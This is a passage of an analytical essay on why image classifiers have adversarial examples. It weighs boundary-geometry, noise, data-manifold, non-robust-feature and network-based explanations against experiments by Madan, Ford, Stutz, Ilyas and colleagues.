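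Madan and colleagues summarize these results as showing that, in high dimensions, most data points lie close to the true boundary between classes. This fits Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, which applies even to a perfect classifier, so the nearby image may really belong to another class. It does not fit the two spheres, because every point on the inner sphere is exactly 0.3 from the outer one. The network's errors lie near correctly classified points on the same sphere, so they are no closer to the other class than those points are.

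### Errors in random noise

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) reached the same conclusion by studying noisy images in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They added to each pixel value an independent random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They asked how far the original image must be from its nearest error if a share $\mu$ of its noisy versions are misclassified.

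For a classifier with a flat boundary, the errors fill the *half-space* on the far side. Only noise perpendicular to the boundary can carry a picture across it, and in that one direction the noise is a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. The distance to the nearest error is therefore

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With $\sigma=0.1$ and $\mu=0.01$, the distance to the nearest error is $0.1\times2.33=0.23$. A typical noisy picture is much further from the original, at a distance of $\sigma\sqrt n$. For CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072 values, this is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. In three dimensions, a typical noisy example would be 0.17 away, closer than the nearest error.

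Neural networks have curved boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that the formula fitted most of their test images fairly well. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy versions at $\sigma=0.08$ were classified as "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the original, and a gradient search found one at 0.189. Another search found an image with a different wrong label only 0.024 away, so the formula can overestimate the distance to the nearest error when several wrong categories are nearby.

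Clean photographs rarely contain such noise, so dataset bias could explain why a network trained on them makes errors on noisy pictures. Ford and colleagues therefore also trained a network on CIFAR-10 pictures with noise of $\sigma=0.15$. It classified 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly, but only 77.5% of new pictures with the same noise. Because the training and test noise matched, its errors on the other 22.5% were in-distribution. The gap between the two accuracies suggests that the network had too few different pictures to learn from.

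### Two boxes of random numbers

Madan and colleagues tested these ideas on lists of numbers instead of images. Every number in a list is drawn uniformly between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other. Geometrically, the classes are two separate boxes, so checking whether the first number is above 15 is enough to classify every example correctly.

They trained five-layer networks on this task and attacked those that classified more than 99% of new examples correctly. They also attacked networks in two cases with only 1,000 training examples, where accuracy was lower. CMA-Search started from 1,000 correctly classified examples, and an error counted only if it lay inside the box of its class. The attack rate stayed close to 100% until the training set was very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the number of training examples needed for robustness almost 100-fold.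 In 500 dimensions, even 10 million were not enough.

As the training set grew, errors moved further from the starting examples until they lay outside the box and no longer counted as in-distribution. More data from the same distribution therefore removed in-distribution errors, but the amount needed rose rapidly.

A made-up classifier shows how high accuracy and a high attack rate can coexist here. Suppose it averages 20 numbers and puts the dividing line at 8 instead of 15. Random examples from the lower box average above 8 less than once in a trillion draws, so neither training nor testing would reveal the mistake. But a list of twenty 9s is inside the box and gets the wrong label, and a search that can change all the numbers together will reach misclassified lists like this from any starting point.

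The same example shows that an attack rate of 100% does not mean that errors are close. Raising the average of a typical list from 0 to 8 requires moving it about 36 units, roughly the distance between two random examples in the box. Madan and colleagues let this search run for up to 1,500 rounds, 100 times the limit for images, and their published procedure does not limit how far it can move within the box. The average distances to the errors are therefore better evidence of how close the errors are than the attack rates.

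#### The starting weights

Robustness varied a lot between networks trained on equally large datasets. To find out why, Madan and colleagues took one robust network, trained on 100,000 examples in 20 dimensions, and changed one source of randomness at a time.

| What changed | Attack rate |
|---|---|
| Random choices in the search | 14% |
| Random choices during training | 22% |
| The sample of training examples | 8% |
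| The network's starting weights | 99% |

Networks trained on the same examples but with new starting weights were almost always vulnerable. Using a new sample of examples made little difference. This is evidence that the training data is not the only cause, because one dataset produced both robust and vulnerable networks. However, the comparison began with a network chosen for its robustness, so vulnerability may be the normal result at this size, and the original starting weights may have been unusually favorable.

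#### Training on the errors

In 100 dimensions, Madan and colleagues also trained again on 100,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 errors that the search had found. The attack rate remained 100%. They explain that the errors already belonged to the training distribution, so adding them only made the training set slightly larger.

That explanation fits poorly with their theory, which says that training sets contain too few examples near the boundary. If the theory is right, the added errors are those rare examples and should help far more than 20,000 random ones. Perhaps they did not help because a boundary in 100 dimensions can be wrong in too many directions for 20,000 examples to correct. The reason may also be that the experimenters added the errors only once, whereas adversarial training usually finds new ones as the network changes. VIAT, which kept updating its search, greatly improved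 accuracy on difficult camera views.

### A misplaced boundary or an erratic function

Madan and colleagues considered two explanations for the errors in the boxes. The first is that the network learned an erratic function, with small spikes of wrong answers all over the box. Better *regularization*, discouraging needlessly complicated functions during training, would then remove the spikes. The second, which they call the ground-truth boundary theory, is that the function is smooth but changes from one class to the other in the wrong place, because the training set contained almost no examples near the boundary. Better regularization would not help in that case.

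To choose between the theories, they drew *church-window plots*, which are flat slices through the space of examples. One axis runs from a correctly classified example towards the error the search found, and the other runs in a random direction at right angles. They ran the network on a grid of points and coloured correct answers white, errors inside the box red and points outside the box black. Every plot showed an unbroken white area, then a red band, then black. The errors formed one continuous region at the edge of the box, as the boundary theory predicts.

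The plots are good evidence that the errors they show are not isolated spikes, but each plot covers only two of the 20 or more directions. One of those two leads to an error that the search had already found by moving towards low confidence, and such a search would tend to find large regions at the edge and miss narrow spikes elsewhere. A random sample of slices, or a count of errors far from the edge, would be a fairer test.

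No data fall between the boxes, so any surface in the gap separates the classes perfectly, and there is no single "ground-truth boundary". The network makes errors because its boundary cuts off part of a box.

### From boxes to camera settings

Madan and colleagues argue that the errors on rendered objects also support the boundary theory. But the theorems are about data with many dimensions, and the camera search adjusts only three to ten numbers.

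An inequality that Shafahi and colleagues prove for the cube gives an idea of how much geometry alone can explain. Suppose that camera settings fill a cube evenly, with each setting running from 0 to 1, and that a network is wrong for a quarter of them, about ResNet18's error rate. Then at least half of all settings lie within

$$\frac{-\Phi^{-1}(0.25)}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\approx0.27$$

of an error, in any number of dimensions. With 3,072 dimensions, this is about 1% of the typical distance between two random points. With ten it is about 21%, which nobody would call a subtle change. The errors that CMA-Search found were on average only 1.83% of the settings' range away. The real settings do not fill a cube exactly, and that average leaves out failed searches, but the gap is too large for these details to matter much. High-dimensional geometry does not explain why the camera errors are so close.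 They must be spread through the space of settings in many places instead of lying in one compact region.

Other results also suggest that the number of dimensions is not the main factor. Madan and colleagues report successful attacks on box data with as few as five dimensions. On rendered objects, the light search had more settings to adjust than the camera search but succeeded less often, though this may be because lighting affects the image less.

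A more basic difference between the boxes and the rendered objects is that in the boxes, the numbers determine the class, so the space of numbers can have a boundary between classes. In the rendered dataset, the same ten camera numbers go with a chair as often as with a piano, so the space of camera settings has no true class boundary. Any such boundary must lie among the images, between pictures of chairs and tables that look almost alike. The theory would then predict errors mainly on ambiguous pictures, which a test with human observers could check.

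Madan and colleagues write that they could not repeat their church-window plots for rendered objects because the transition between two object categories is hard to define. This leaves open which of their two hypotheses holds for images. Their map of ResNet18's errors shows no clear pattern across camera settings, and it resembles their sketch of an erratic function at least as much as it resembles a misplaced boundary. Engstrom and colleagues also found errors scattered among correct answers when they rotated photographs. But a single boundary among images could cross the space of camera settings many times, so scattered errors do not rule out a misplaced boundary.

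Ford and colleagues drew church-window plots for photographs, but they varied pixel values rather than camera settings. In the slices they highlight, the errors from random noise and from a directed search lie in the same connected region, which has a nearly flat edge. Other slices in their appendix are more complicated. Similar plots along two camera settings, coloured by whether the network is right, could show whether camera errors form bands or isolated spots, without requiring a definition of the class boundary.

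### Errors on the data manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) assume that the images in a dataset lie on a *manifold*, a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. For a rendered chair, moving the camera or the lights moves the image along this surface. They distinguish adversarial examples that stay on the manifold from those that leave it, and argue that the first kind are ordinary generalization errors.

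One of their datasets is a close relative of Madan and colleagues' rendered objects. A program took the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, slanted, resized and rotated them by amounts drawn evenly from fixed ranges. The rotation could reach 90° either way. Because the program is known, so is the manifold. Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 of these pictures and attacked them in two ways:

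- Changing the pixels directly. When they looked for the valid letter picture closest to each altered one, they almost always got the original picture back. The attack had left the manifold nearly at right angles.
- Changing the shift, slant, size and rotation. This produced misclassified pictures that belonged to the distribution, though such errors were much harder to find.

They define an on-manifold adversarial example as one whose original label is still the most probable under the true distribution, so an "E" that has turned into an "F" does not count. This condition excludes the ambiguous cases in Fawzi and colleagues' theorem, where the nearby image may belong to another class.

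According to Stutz and colleagues, more training data makes networks more robust to on-manifold changes but not to ordinary pixel attacks. Training with on-manifold errors also improves accuracy on new images. If the camera errors are on-manifold, as the evenly sampled settings suggest, the attack rate should fall as the training set grows, and it should follow the average error rate. Madan and colleagues' results fit both predictions. In their box experiment, enough data eventually made networks robust, and across their seven networks, accuracy and attack rate were strongly correlated.

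The box data therefore support both Stutz and colleagues' account and the boundary theory. The two accounts differ mainly in how much training data they suggest a network needs. Madan and colleagues argue that the amount grows exponentially with the dimension, which would make it impractical to fix the errors by adding data for scenes with dozens of settings. However, they measured this growth in networks with no built-in knowledge of the task, trained on examples whose numbers were all independent. Camera settings are different because a convolutional network can reuse what it has learned about an object in one part of the frame when the object appears in another.

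Training the same network on, say, 100, 300 and 1,000 pictures of each rendered object would show which expectation is more accurate. If the attack rate fell as fast as the error rate, the boundary theory would have little left to explain.

### Useful but fragile features

If the errors came from patterns that really do predict the category, more data of the same kind would not help. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that many adversarial examples come from such patterns. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that correlates with the label, including patterns that people cannot see and that a tiny change can reverse.

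They define a *feature* as a function $f$ that assigns a number to each image, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For two categories labelled $y=1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst permitted change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb E[y\,f(x)]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\min_{\delta}\,y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0.$$

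A *non-robust feature* meets the first condition but not the second. Ordinary training depends only on the first, so it does not distinguish between robust and non-robust features.

The main experiment tests whether such features carry real information:

1. Train an ordinary network on photographs.
2. Take a picture of one category, such as a dog, and choose another category, such as cat.
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the network answers "cat", and label the altered picture "cat". To a person, it is a mislabelled dog.
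4. Do this for the whole training set, then train a new network on the altered pictures and their new labels.
5. Test the new network on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

The new network classified the normal photographs well, although its training labels looked wrong to people. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that also distinguish real cats from real dogs. In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues removed features that a robust network did not use. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting pictures had good accuracy both with and without attacks, so the vulnerability depended on the data as well as the training method.

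This explanation places the cause in the data, but not in dataset bias in the sense of missing views or a mismatch between training and use, because the fragile features are just as predictive in new photographs from the same source. It implies that a larger sample from the same distribution would contain the same features.

The theory fits pixel attacks better than camera movements. Suppose a feature indicates "chair" from one direction and "table" after the camera turns by 2°. If cameras are sampled evenly, the training data include both views, so the wrong answer makes the feature less useful and training should reduce its weight. Natural photographs hardly ever contain a hidden pixel pattern in reversed form, so such reversals don't make the pattern less useful during training. A feature that fails only in small, scattered patches of camera settings could still be useful on average, so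 the theory could still explain some camera errors.

Ilyas and colleagues' method could test this. An experimenter would label each misclassified rendering with the network's wrong answer, train a new network on those renderings alone, and see whether it recognized ordinary renderings better than chance. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite Nakkiran, who constructed some without useful features.

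Two papers look for a cause in the network. In reply to Ilyas and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples exist even in convolutional networks with random weights. The proof covers networks of any fixed depth and any width, and uses an isoperimetric inequality for rotations in high-dimensional space. A network with random weights has not learned from any images, so biased training data cannot have caused its sensitivity. However, training changes the weights, and the theorem does not establish how much of this sensitivity remains after training or whether it affects changes as constrained as a camera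 movement.
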